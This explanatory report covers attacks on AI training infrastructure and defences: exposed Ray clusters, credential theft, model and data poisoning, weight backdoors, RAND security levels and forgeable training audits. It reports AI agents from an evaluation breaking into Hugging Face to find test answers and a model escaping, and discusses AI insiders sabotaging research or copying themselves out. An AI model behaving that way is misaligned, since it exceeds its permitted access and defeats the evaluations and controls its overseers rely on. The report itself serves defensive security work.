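Since at least September 2023, criminals have been running their own programs on other people's AI clusters without needing to steal a login. They get in through Ray, an open-source program that spreads work such as model training across many machines. Anyscale, which maintains the program, lists Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among Ray's users, according to *ShadowRay*, the security company Oligo's account of the first attacks.

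### Why anyone could run a job

Researchers send jobs to a Ray cluster through an interface, which they can reach from a web page called the dashboard. A job can contain any command. By default, Ray did not check who sent a job, and it had no way to limit what each user could do, according to SecurityWeek's *Ray AI Framework Vulnerability Exploited to Hack Hundreds of Clusters*. Anyone who could reach the interface over a network could therefore control the cluster.

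This is tolerable on a private network that only the research team can reach, but many clusters were open to the internet. Companies copy ready-made set-up files to save time, and Oligo Security found that these files made the dashboard accept connections from every network the machine was on. Ray's own guide for Kubernetes, a system for managing clusters, encouraged the same setting. An engineer who followed the instructions could expose a cluster's controls to the internet without realising it.

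### The dispute over whether it was a flaw

In late 2023, security researchers reported five vulnerabilities in Ray. Anyscale fixed four but disputed the fifth, that Ray doesn't check who submits jobs. It argued that "Ray's security boundary is outside of the Ray cluster" and that the missing check was "not in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug" (quoted in Security Boulevard, *Hundreds of Clusters Attacked Due to Unpatched Flaw in Ray AI Framework*, 2024).

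Anyscale's position had some merit, because Ray is designed to run whatever code its users send, and Anyscale had told them in the documentation to keep it on a controlled network. Adding permissions would also have been complicated and might have broken existing programs. Anyscale said it would add authentication in a later version, and in March 2024 it released tools that help users check whether they have accidentally exposed a cluster.

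But a warning in the documentation protects only those who read it, and industry experts who spoke to Oligo Security had never heard of the problem. The dispute also made clusters less safe. The flaw had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, but the public record marked it as "disputed", and many scanning tools skip disputed entries. Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities didn't list it. A company could therefore scan its software, find nothing wrong and still be running an open cluster.

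*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), Oligo Security's report on a later campaign, says that the main vulnerability databases listed the flaw by November 2025. There was still no fixed version to install, so users had to protect the cluster themselves.

### What attackers took, and whether they altered models

MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of cyberattacks, dates the first campaign from September 2023 to March 2024. The campaign began before the flaw became public in November 2023, so at least some of the attackers had found it on their own. Oligo Security found hundreds of compromised clusters, each with many machines.

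The attackers mostly used the machines to mine cryptocurrency, though they also had access to much more valuable things. The evidence of what they did with that access varies.

| What the access allowed | What Oligo Security found |
|---|---|
| Mining cryptocurrency | Miners running on most of the clusters it reported, or hidden remote access |
| Stealing passwords | Records of successful commands that copied password files |
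| Copying company databases | Database passwords exposed on the machines |
| Replacing models published on Hugging Face | Access tokens with permission to overwrite models |
| Changing a model during training | Compromised clusters with AI workloads, but no altered model |

Oligo Security warned that attackers could "infect models during the training phase". Anyone who can run commands on a training machine, as these attackers could, can usually change the data, code or checkpoints there. The warning isn't evidence that anyone did. The miners had little reason to tamper with models, because a model that behaved oddly might lead its owner to search the machines and discover the mining.

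However, Oligo Security could have missed an altered model, because much of its evidence came from the clusters' job histories and running programs. These would reveal a cryptocurrency miner, but they might not show whether someone had edited a saved checkpoint months earlier. The owner would need to compare the checkpoint with a clean copy to find out.

Oligo Security estimated that the machines and computing power attackers might have compromised were worth almost $1 billion. It noted that the most expensive machines cost up to $858,480 a year to rent. At that price, $1 billion would rent about 1,200 machines for a year. The estimate needs careful reading because it covers what was at risk, not what the victims lost, and because Oligo sells protection against attacks of this kind.

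### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

The second campaign, which Lumelsky and Elbaz identified in early November 2025, may have begun in September 2024. Different attackers used the same flaw, and their software spread from one exposed cluster to another. The attackers seem to have written some of it with a language model, since the code contained explanatory comments like those chatbots add.

By then, more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first report. Attackers had compromised only some of these servers, and others were honeypots that researchers had set up to attract attacks. Still, the growth suggests that two years of warnings had not kept up with the number of people installing Ray.

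Mining was again the main purpose. The attackers tried to use only about 60% of a cluster's processors so that the owner would be less likely to notice. They particularly wanted Nvidia's A100 GPUs, which cost $3 to $4 an hour each to rent. At those rates, renting 60% of a 100-GPU cluster would cost about $4,300 to $5,800 a day.

Several criminal groups competed for the same machines and often shut down the owners' jobs as well as each other's miners. A research team could mistake such an interruption for an ordinary hardware failure, like those that hid the sabotage at ByteDance. Ray's own monitoring might not help, since on one cluster it showed the GPUs as idle while a hidden program was using almost 24 gigabytes of GPU memory.

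In August 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported attacks on other exposed AI systems. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes intruders who exploited LiteLLM gateways, servers that pass requests to AI models, to collect credentials and mine cryptocurrency. The intruders got in through exposed servers, not through malicious LiteLLM releases like those that reached Mercor.

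### Isolating a cluster

The basic remedy for the Ray attacks is to keep the job interface off the internet. A firewall can block outside connections, and researchers who work from home can connect through a private network that checks their identity. Anyscale and its critics agree on this, although they describe the flaw differently.

A firewall around the cluster doesn't stop a dishonest employee or an intruder who has taken over an employee's laptop, because both are already inside. The job interface also needs its own login, with separate permissions for each project. Jobs should run without administrator rights. Oligo Security found that many clusters ran with full privileges, so an attacker who could start one job could take over everything.

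Outgoing connections need limits too. In the 2025 campaign, infected machines checked a public website for new instructions every 15 minutes, and the miners had to report their work to an outside server. Restricting a cluster to approved addresses would block both connections. This is inconvenient because researchers constantly download packages and datasets. A developer can keep approved copies on an internal server, but then has to protect that server especially well.

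Finally, the operator should measure GPU use with something other than the program that schedules the jobs. The operator could track electricity consumption, since a GPU mining cryptocurrency uses far more power than an idle one.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

A firewall doesn't stop an attack that arrives in a file the cluster is supposed to process. This happened in July 2026 at Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for developers to download. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the intruders were AI agents from an OpenAI evaluation that were looking for the answers to a test.

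Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, traces the intrusion to the system that processes datasets. Two parts of that system could run code contained in a dataset or its settings, which allowed a malicious dataset to take control of a processing machine. From there, the agents collected credentials for cloud services and clusters and got into several internal clusters over a weekend.

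The intruders reached "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials used by Hugging Face's services. The company did not name the datasets or the services. When it published its disclosure, it was still working out whether the intrusion had affected any partner or customer data.

The company noticed the attack because it uses a language model to sort security alerts, and several alerts pointed to the same intrusion. Forlini dates the agents' activity from July 9 to July 13. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches an engineer within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend had slowed its response.

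To find out what the agents had done, Hugging Face had other AI agents read a log of more than 17,000 events. This took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused much of the work because the log was full of attack commands, and their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face recommends that other defenders choose and test such a model before they need one.

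Hugging Face closed the two routes that let a dataset run code, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It also tightened the rules on what can run on its clusters, hired outside investigators and reported the attack to law enforcement. As a precaution, it advised users to replace their access tokens.

### How sure is it that nobody changed the public files?

Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces, the applications that users host on the site. It also said it had verified that its own published packages and container images were clean. It didn't explain in its disclosure how it checked any of these, and its finding about models and datasets doesn't cover private ones.

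Tampering is unlikely, given what is known about the agents. They were looking for answers, which required reading files but not changing them. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later technical report, told Forlini that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to a cloud service, they used a setting that only simulates the result. Most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed.

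This is reassuring about these intruders, but future ones might want to corrupt other companies' training runs, which would give them a strong reason to change a popular dataset or model. It would be safer for a host to process each unfamiliar dataset on a temporary machine that holds no credentials and cannot reach the rest of the network. A malicious file could then take over only a machine that the host was about to delete.

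### Where credentials and permissions fail

In both cases, the intruders found credentials on the first machines they reached. That is common, judging by Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer*, a study from IBM's X-Force Red. Companies hire this team to test their security by attacking them, and *Becoming the trainer* describes seven attacks on training systems that the team has carried out for clients. The table shows some of the weak points and Hawkins's remedies.

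| Weak point | What goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Notebooks, documents in which researchers write and run code | Passwords appear in plain text | Keep passwords in a separate, encrypted store |
| Shared drives and public code | Employees leave access tokens there | Give tokens expiry dates and require a second proof of identity at login |
| Rented cloud machines | Settings contain keys to other systems | Restrict who can use each machine, and delete unused ones |
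| Storage for finished models | Too many accounts can replace files | Limit access, log every change and check files for tampering |

Automatic updates are another weak point. Many training systems fetch the latest code from a repository and run it, so an intruder who can edit the repository can run code on the cluster without a login. Requiring a second person to approve each change to shared code would make this attack harder, and it would also have helped at ByteDance.

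Hawkins could replace a model on SageMaker, Amazon's service for training and running models, using an account that had only read access to SageMaker, because the account could also write to the storage where SageMaker keeps its files. An administrator who reviewed only the SageMaker permissions would have thought the account was harmless. Administrators therefore need to check permissions at every layer that can change a model, including storage and backups.

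Hawkins also suggests searching the logs for an account that lists the available models, downloads one and uploads a replacement within 24 hours. Some honest researchers will do the same when updating a model, so the owner would have to check each alert. Hawkins doesn't report how often each kind of attack succeeded, and the study can't show which weakness is most common.

### What a tampered file could do

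Hawkins uses "model poisoning" to mean hiding a command in a model file so that the machine runs the command when somebody loads the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this from a backdoor in the weights. The hidden command is ordinary malware, which a scanner may find, whereas a backdoor in the weights is harmful behaviour the model has learned and contains no malicious code.

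The difference matters less once the model is an agent that can run commands. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of attacks on post-training, discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can hijack coding agents. The harms it describes include remote code execution, where an attacker runs commands on somebody else's computer. A coding agent already has permission to run commands, so a backdoor only has to make it run a harmful one.

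An attacker might not have to change much of a hosted dataset, since a few hundred poisoned examples can be enough to create a simple backdoor, even when the dataset is very large. If an attacker added 250 poisoned documents to a dataset of a million, a developer who read 1,000 documents at random would have only about a 22% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

A checkpoint can be even easier to change, because the attacker doesn't have to train it. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes an attack that plants a backdoor in an agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a model. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the edited agent runs the attacker's command when a particular trigger appears.

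Testing a downloaded checkpoint before use may not reveal a backdoor. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, researchers used poisoned examples to teach Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to consult an outside tool that the attacker controlled. After this stage, the models consulted the tool at most 0.2% of the time. At that rate, there is a 37% chance that 500 test prompts would show no sign of the backdoor.

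Ordinary reinforcement learning then raised the rate to between 40% and 98% on prompts like those in training, and to between 13% and 30% on new ones. The tool gave correct answers, so the models earned higher rewards by using it than by working alone. Its answers could also train biases into the models, such as a preference for a brand, that remained even when the models no longer consulted the tool.

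The researchers used language models as auditors, but these were little help, since only 4.5% of the cases they flagged were real. The researchers recommend watching a model's behaviour during and after reinforcement learning. Limits on outgoing connections should also stop this attack, because a model on an isolated cluster could not reach the attacker's tool.

### Checking downloaded files

A developer can deal with malware in model files with fairly little effort. Microsoft recommends malware scanning as part of the first line of defence. Using a file format that stores only numbers, such as safetensors, also helps, because Pickle, the older Python format that Hawkins used, can run code when someone opens the file. If a model is available only in a risky format, the developer can convert it on an isolated machine.

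Fingerprints can also reveal changes to downloaded files. Comparing a file's fingerprint with the publisher's would detect the 250 extra documents every time, whereas reading a sample would usually miss them. The comparison takes minutes, even for a large dataset.

However, the fingerprint has to come from somewhere the attacker can't change. An intruder who controls the host could replace the file and the fingerprint together. So could someone with a stolen access token, like those Oligo Security found on Ray clusters, because the host would treat the new file as a genuine update from its owner. Signed files reduce this risk if the publisher, like a data supplier, keeps the signing key on a separate system.

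For an important training run, a developer can pin models and datasets just as it pins software packages, and store the checked copies where researchers can read but not replace them. Later tampering on the host would not affect the run.

None of this helps if the publisher's original already contains a backdoor, because the fingerprint will match. Microsoft reports that leading AI agents can spot the unusual edits left by its ten-neuron attack, so inspecting the weights would be worthwhile. A backdoor learned in training may be harder to find this way, since training usually changes many weights by small amounts.

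## Security levels for AI developers: the RAND proposal

Firewalls, fingerprints and identity checks each stop only some attackers, and few developers can afford every protection, so they have to decide which attackers to plan for. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) proposes five security levels, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the level below it. The levels are designed to prevent theft of model weights, but many of the measures also make it harder to tamper with a training run.

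### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND focused on weights for two reasons. A thief who has them can use the model without the developer's restrictions and without paying for training, which reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4. Weights are also easier to guard than other secrets. They fill terabytes, so a developer can watch for large transfers, whereas an engineer can carry a model's design in their head. Training data is harder to protect because developers take much of it from public websites or buy it from other companies.

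The researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 ways an attacker could get the weights. These include exploiting unpatched software, using stolen passwords, eavesdropping, compromising suppliers, bribery and armed break-ins. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods somewhere. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

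The experts rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker. Eight routes scored 1 for the three weakest classes but higher for state hackers. RAND used these scores to assign defences to security levels. For example, if criminal syndicates could use a route but weaker attackers could not, RAND assigned the defence against it to the level meant to stop criminal syndicates.

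| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Two-step logins, regular software updates, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive actions, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, dishonest employees | Tightly restricted access to weights, a programme to detect insiders, two independent layers of defence |
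| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, protection of weights while in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Complete network isolation, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Each level also includes everything in the levels below it. SL3 is the first to cover dishonest employees, so a company could meet SL2 and still have little protection against someone like the ByteDance intern.

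The growing number of layers is meant to make up for attackers' unknown abilities. If an attacker had a one-in-ten chance of getting past each layer, they would get past two layers 1% of the time, four layers 0.01% of the time, and eight layers once in 100 million attempts. But the probabilities multiply this way only if the layers are independent. An administrator whose login opened all eight layers would need only one password to get past them.

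The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded that nobody could reach SL5 in 2024 and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

### Building towards level five

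In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the 2024 report's lead author, proposed a national effort to reach SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its participants include AI companies, data centre operators and chip providers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

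*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the group's first draft of detailed requirements. The requirements are designed for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to arrange, such as secure buildings and new features in AI chips.

Under the draft, a developer would train its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Smaller areas inside that network, called weight enclaves, would hold the weights. Only tested and signed software could run in an enclave, and researchers could not write and run code there interactively. Hardware would limit how fast data could leave. Only people with the company's highest clearance could enter the secure rooms without an escort, and two of them would have to be present at all times.

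Thiergart and colleagues also widen the aim of SL5 to include protecting the integrity of models as well as preventing theft. The assets they want to protect include training inputs that an attacker could poison.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the original scheme to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. It sets five levels for protecting them and lists 44 ways to obtain them. It, too, is mainly about secrets getting out.

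### How well theft protection prevents tampering

RAND left data poisoning and model integrity out of its 2024 security levels, although it drew on a draft taxonomy of machine learning attacks by NIST, the US standards agency. The table compares how some of the measures would work against theft and against tampering.

| Measure | Against theft of weights | Against tampering with training |
|---|---|---|
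| Fewer people with access to weights | Fewer people can copy them | Fewer people can alter a checkpoint, but raters never needed access |
| Network isolation | Blocks remote intruders and outgoing copies | Blocks remote intruders, but training data still has to come in |
| Limit on outgoing data | Makes copying very slow | Almost no effect |
| Encryption of stored weights | Makes a stolen disk useless | Little effect on someone authorised to save new weights |
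| Comparing machines with a clean reference copy | Can reveal spyware | Can reveal altered training software |
| Running only approved software | Blocks many of a thief's tools | Blocks unapproved code, but not false labels |

Comparing files with a clean copy, which RAND includes at SL3, would probably have revealed the altered PyTorch files at ByteDance. Requiring approval by two people also helps against both kinds of attack.

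The limit on outgoing data is much more one-sided, because it would slow the theft of a model but do little to prevent label tampering. At 100 kilobytes a second, copying a two-terabyte model would take about 230 days, but a list of 212 labels to flip would fit in a short message. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about the limit even as a defence against theft. Some considered it extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought it would be ineffective and severely disrupt legitimate work.

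The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some wanting a few dozen at most. That limit would leave fewer employees in a position to steal or sabotage them, but it would not affect a rating project with 5,000 contractors.

Copying well-guarded weights may take the resources of a state, but anyone with a rating job can submit a false label. A developer could therefore reach SL4 and still train on data that a few amateurs had poisoned.

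### Inspecting data on the way in

Even a completely isolated network has to accept some data from outside. Thiergart and colleagues would hold this data in a staging area, physically separate from the internal systems, while software screened it for poisoned examples and other hostile content. People would then review all or a sample of the flagged data. Data that failed the checks would stay in quarantine.

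The best available detectors are not good enough against a skilled attacker. Suppose a developer screened 100,000 preference pairs, 2,000 of them poisoned, with a detector as good as the best one tested in the BADREWARD experiment on images. It would catch 480 of the poisoned pairs (24%) and miss 1,520. It would also flag about 4,900 honest pairs, so reviewers would see about ten honest pairs for every poisoned one.

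In May 2025, the US National Security Agency published *AI Data Security*, written with the cyber defence agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It advises organisations to record where their data came from and every change to it. Each person who changes the data should sign the new version, and nobody should be able to erase earlier entries. The advice specifically covers RLHF data. The agencies also want developers to verify the database before each training run, and to abort the run and audit the data if the check fails.

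If the developer later became suspicious of a rater, it could use these records to find and remove all of that rater's work, though the records can't show whether a rater was honest.

The agencies also cover data from the web. Some public datasets contain only links, and an attacker can buy expired web addresses and replace the material there. An attacker could buy enough of them to poison one such dataset, COYO-700M, for as little as $60. A developer can detect the replacements if the dataset's creators published a fingerprint of each original file.

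Some of the NSA guidance is less suitable for backdoors. It recommends adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but that did little against the backdoors studied by Souly and colleagues, and it strengthened the one planted by Clarke and colleagues. The guidance also treats sudden changes in a model's performance as a sign of an attack, but a backdoored model may perform normally until someone uses the trigger.

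The agencies recommend filtering out poisoned data with checks such as looking for statistical outliers, but say it is not yet practical to prescribe precise methods. Their guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI in their own operations, so for a leading developer it is a useful minimum rather than a complete plan.

### What developers promise

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It recommends that the industry adopt security roughly equal to SL4 for AI that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or that could automate AI research. Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own.

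The company's old policy was firmer. It committed the company to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic (2026), which announced the new approach in February, argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. The company still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

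As an integrity measure, Anthropic plans to collect logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders. The AI would also look for training data or processes that conflict with the company's constitution, its public description of how its models should behave. Anthropic also recommends that the industry adopt controls that would restrain even a company's chief executive.

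Anthropic had chosen and begun two ambitious security research projects by April 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. The public version omits some details of current protections to avoid helping attackers. Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as public targets, not firm commitments.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, does not name a RAND level. The company promises to protect the confidentiality and integrity of its critical assets, which include weights and training data. Most of the specific measures, such as encryption, detailed logs and approval by several people, concern weights. OpenAI also screens employees and contractors and monitors its systems for unusual activity. It lists no specific defence against false labels, though it says the list is incomplete.

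A separate policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards during development, not just at release, for models that reach its "Critical" threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company said in August 2026 it was rewriting this policy because its models were approaching or reaching such thresholds. OpenAI also promised to monitor models more closely throughout development and to apply security safeguards earlier.

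Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is one of 12 company policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR, which evaluates AI models, identifies protecting model weights from unauthorised access as a common element. This also makes it harder for an outsider to alter a finished model, but it doesn't protect against poisoned training data.

### Which attackers to plan for

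Outsiders have little evidence on whether developers meet the RAND levels, and the two assessments cited here are not audits. The Substack essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* places the leading AI companies at roughly SL3, which would mean they can stop criminal syndicates and insiders but not states. RAND's 2026 report says only that most leading developers might already use the measures at the lower levels.

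SL3 may be a generous estimate. According to the essay, outsiders used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos on the day the company began its limited release. Even if the estimate is right for weights, we can infer little from it about the security of a supplier's labels.

AI has also made some attackers more capable since RAND's experts gave their ratings in 2024. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a test of finding and exploiting security flaws. A version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 broke through a complex simulated network built by the UK AI Security Institute. A small criminal group with a similar model could attempt attacks that used to require a much larger team.

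A developer should therefore not assume that an attacker with little money has little skill. A sensible security plan covers dishonest employees and criminals with capable AI agents at every stage of training, and states when the model is valuable enough. For preference data, the plan also needs to cover hostile raters.

AI agents carried out the intrusion at Hugging Face, and no criminal or state had sent them. Thiergart and colleagues describe a distinct insider threat from AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company. They expect defences against states to help against this threat, but leave specific measures for a later draft. Anthropic's planned search of its logs would cover AI systems as well as people.

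### Security and slower research

The strictest protections would change how researchers work. Under the SL5 draft, even a few lines of code for examining a sensitive model's weights would have to be tested and signed before a researcher could run them. Some of the experts RAND interviewed doubted that the benefits of the higher levels would justify the harm to productivity and collaboration.

Training across several sites would be especially difficult, because each enclave has to fit in one building and any transfer above the data limit has to travel on an encrypted physical device. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites might exchange updates this way once a day, but they call the idea speculative and acknowledge that the rule could make multi-site training infeasible.

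To limit disruption, the RAND proposal applies the strictest rules only inside the enclaves. Elsewhere on the isolated network, AI models could run experiments with unreviewed code on confined machines. RAND also expects leading models to become more valuable for research inside the company than for sale to customers. If so, keeping the best model off the internet would cost less in lost sales than it does now.

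OpenAI's experience suggests how much delay and extra computing a developer may accept for security. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. New monitoring, now mandatory for its most capable runs, adds about 20% to the computing required. OpenAI introduced this monitoring after its own model escaped, and its purpose was not to catch malicious raters.

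Anthropic's concern about falling behind applies to any protection that takes a lot of money or time. A developer that spends a fifth more on computing, or waits months for secure buildings, gives its competitors time to catch up. But a developer may also lose its lead if a rival steals its weights, and it may have to repeat months of training if it discovers a backdoor late.

Many protections for integrity, such as signatures and fingerprints, cost much less than an SL5 building. A large developer could also easily afford to have people review all 5,380 flagged pairs in the earlier screening example, which would take about 180 hours at two minutes per pair. Reading all 100,000 pairs would take more than 3,300 hours, and reviewers could still miss poisoned pairs that looked like honest differences of opinion.

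## Checking a training run afterwards: records, re-runs and searches for triggers

Even a developer with strong security may want evidence after training that nobody tampered with the run. The developer can keep records that let a checker repeat parts of the training, use hardware that signs a statement of what it ran, or search the finished model for a backdoor.

### A record that someone else can re-run

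The basic method has four steps.

1. Before training, the developer computes a cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, of the data, code and settings. By lodging the hashes with an outside party, the developer commits itself to those files.
2. During training, the software saves regular checkpoints and logs which examples it used between them.
3. After training, the developer seals the record by hashing the checkpoints and logs.
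4. A checker then picks some segments at random, a segment being the training between two checkpoints. For each one, the checker loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the training and compares the result with the later checkpoint.

The checker must wait until the record is sealed to choose which segments to re-run, or an attacker could tamper only with the others. Each segment must also start from the exact checkpoint that ended the previous one, and the released model must match the last checkpoint. Otherwise someone could swap the weights between segments or before release.

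*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed an early version of this method to help the owner of a stolen model prove who had trained it, and to check work done on other people's computers. If a run starts from an existing model, their version also requires a record for that model. This matters for post-training, because a clean record of the last stage proves little if someone had already tampered with the starting checkpoint.

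### How many segments to re-run

Suppose a run has 1,000 segments, an attacker has altered 10 of them, and the checker re-runs 50 at random. The chance of catching at least one altered segment is

1 − (950/1000 × 949/999 × … × 941/991) ≈ 40%

If the attacker altered only one segment, the chance is 5%. For a 95% chance of success, the checker would have to re-run about 260 segments if ten were altered, and 950 if only one was.

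An attacker is therefore less likely to be caught if they tamper with as few segments as possible. If someone added 250 poisoned documents at random points in the run, the documents would fall in about 220 segments, and 50 re-runs would almost certainly include at least one of those segments. If all the documents went into one segment, the attacker would have a 95% chance of escaping detection. An attacker who edits a few neurons once, as in Microsoft's ten-neuron attack, would have the same chance.

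A checker might do better by concentrating on segments that look suspicious. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested this on fine-tuning runs, directing most checks to steps with unusual losses or unusually large or small changes to the weights. When the tampering quadrupled the learning rate at five or ten steps, the audit took 49% or 67% less time than with random checks. When the tampering skipped five updates, which left little trace, the audit took 38% longer than with random checks. The researchers also used their knowledge of the tampering to decide how many checks each method needed, which a real checker couldn't do. Keeping a large share of the checks random seems safer against a careful saboteur.

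### Why an honest re-run may not match

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. For example, a machine that keeps only three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel calculations, and different chips combine the parts in different orders. Even the same chip can give different results if it schedules the work differently, as *Hawkeye* (2026) explains.

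The differences are tiny at first, but they accumulate. Jia and colleagues measured them in two image-recognition networks, on a scale where 1 is the distance between two models trained independently. Repeating a single step gave an error of about 0.001. Repeating the smaller network's whole run with the same starting weights, data and data order gave an error of about 0.96, which means the repeated model was almost as far from the original as an independently trained one.

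PyTorch has a setting that removes some of this randomness. It reduced the error for the smaller network to 0.57 but did not help with the larger one, and it slowed training and lowered accuracy. Jia and colleagues therefore re-ran short segments and accepted any result within a set tolerance of the saved checkpoint.

### Forging a record

*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) shows how a forger can exploit the tolerance to produce a false record with almost no computation. Suppose the finished model is at a distance of 1 from a random starting point, and the tolerance is 0.008. The forger marks 1,000 evenly spaced points on a straight line between the two and presents them as checkpoints, each 0.001 from the next. The forger also records a learning rate close to zero, so re-running a segment barely moves the weights and the result is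 about 0.001 from the next checkpoint, well within the tolerance.

In the researchers' experiments, this forgery passed even when the checker re-ran every segment. The forger can list any data in the record, so they could make a backdoored model appear to have been trained on clean data. A tighter tolerance would catch more forgeries but also reject some honest records.

Fang and colleagues' other forgery exploited the way Jia and colleagues chose which segments to re-run. To save time, the checker re-ran only the segments that changed the weights most in each pass through the data. If the checker re-ran five per pass, the forger carried out five large updates properly and invented the rest. The forger can't control which segments are checked if the checker chooses them at random.

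An earlier forgery by Zhang and colleagues was less of a threat because it worked only when the checkpoints were far apart and the tolerance was loose. A checker could defeat it by requiring more frequent checkpoints.

A developer that approves the learning rate before training would notice one close to zero. But Xia and colleagues point out that any tolerance still lets an attacker make a small change in each segment, and these changes can add up to a larger one.

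### Tying the record to the data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, made it harder to attach a false dataset to a real model. They compute a seed, the number that controls the random choices in training, from the data itself:

seed = H(H(example 1), H(example 2), …, H(last example), r)

Here H is the hash function and r is a number the developer picks. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the examples. If someone later changed one character of one example, the seed would change, and the new order would not match the saved checkpoints.

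To test whether the order fits, the checker uses the fact that a model remembers recent examples best:

memorisation = average loss on unseen examples − loss on this example

In a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, average memorisation of each segment's examples was highest at the checkpoint saved just after the model trained on them. Fake checkpoints on a straight line between two models didn't show this pattern. A record that joined two separate runs didn't show it either, because the model after the join hadn't memorised the examples before it. The checker needs to test only 1% of the examples, which takes about 1.3% as much computing as the original training, not counting re-runs of suspicious segments.

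The memorisation test can't reveal data left out of the record, because the checker doesn't know what to test. Choi and colleagues secretly added computer code, equal to 5% of the segment's data, to one training segment. The test found nothing, but the weights changed by a suspicious amount and a re-run gave a different result. They acknowledge that smaller additions could escape detection and that their method cannot yet detect an inserted backdoor. This is a serious gap, because 250 documents can be enough to insert one.

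The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates new answers as it trains, so nobody can hash the complete data in advance. It might work for DPO, which uses a fixed file of preference pairs, but Choi and colleagues tested it only on pretraining.

For reinforcement learning, a developer can instead log events as they happen. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a system that links the hashes of training events in a chain, so that changing an old entry breaks every later link. A checker repeats each recorded action and confirms that it leads to the recorded result and reward. With a language model, the checker could run the reward model again on each saved answer. But the replay doesn't show that the logging program recorded what actually happened during training. The study also covered only two small environments.

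### Making re-runs exact

The checker would need no tolerance if every re-run matched to the last digit. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) achieved this when pretraining a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. Their software makes every type of chip add numbers in the same order and round them the same way. It also fixes the order of the data, however many machines take part. Anyone can repeat a training step on a single NVIDIA GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer, and compare the hash of the result with the published one.

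One undeclared document would almost certainly change the hash for the step that used it, but somebody has to repeat that step to notice. The run had about 81,000 steps, so the researchers want volunteers to share the work. A thousand volunteers would each repeat about 81 steps.

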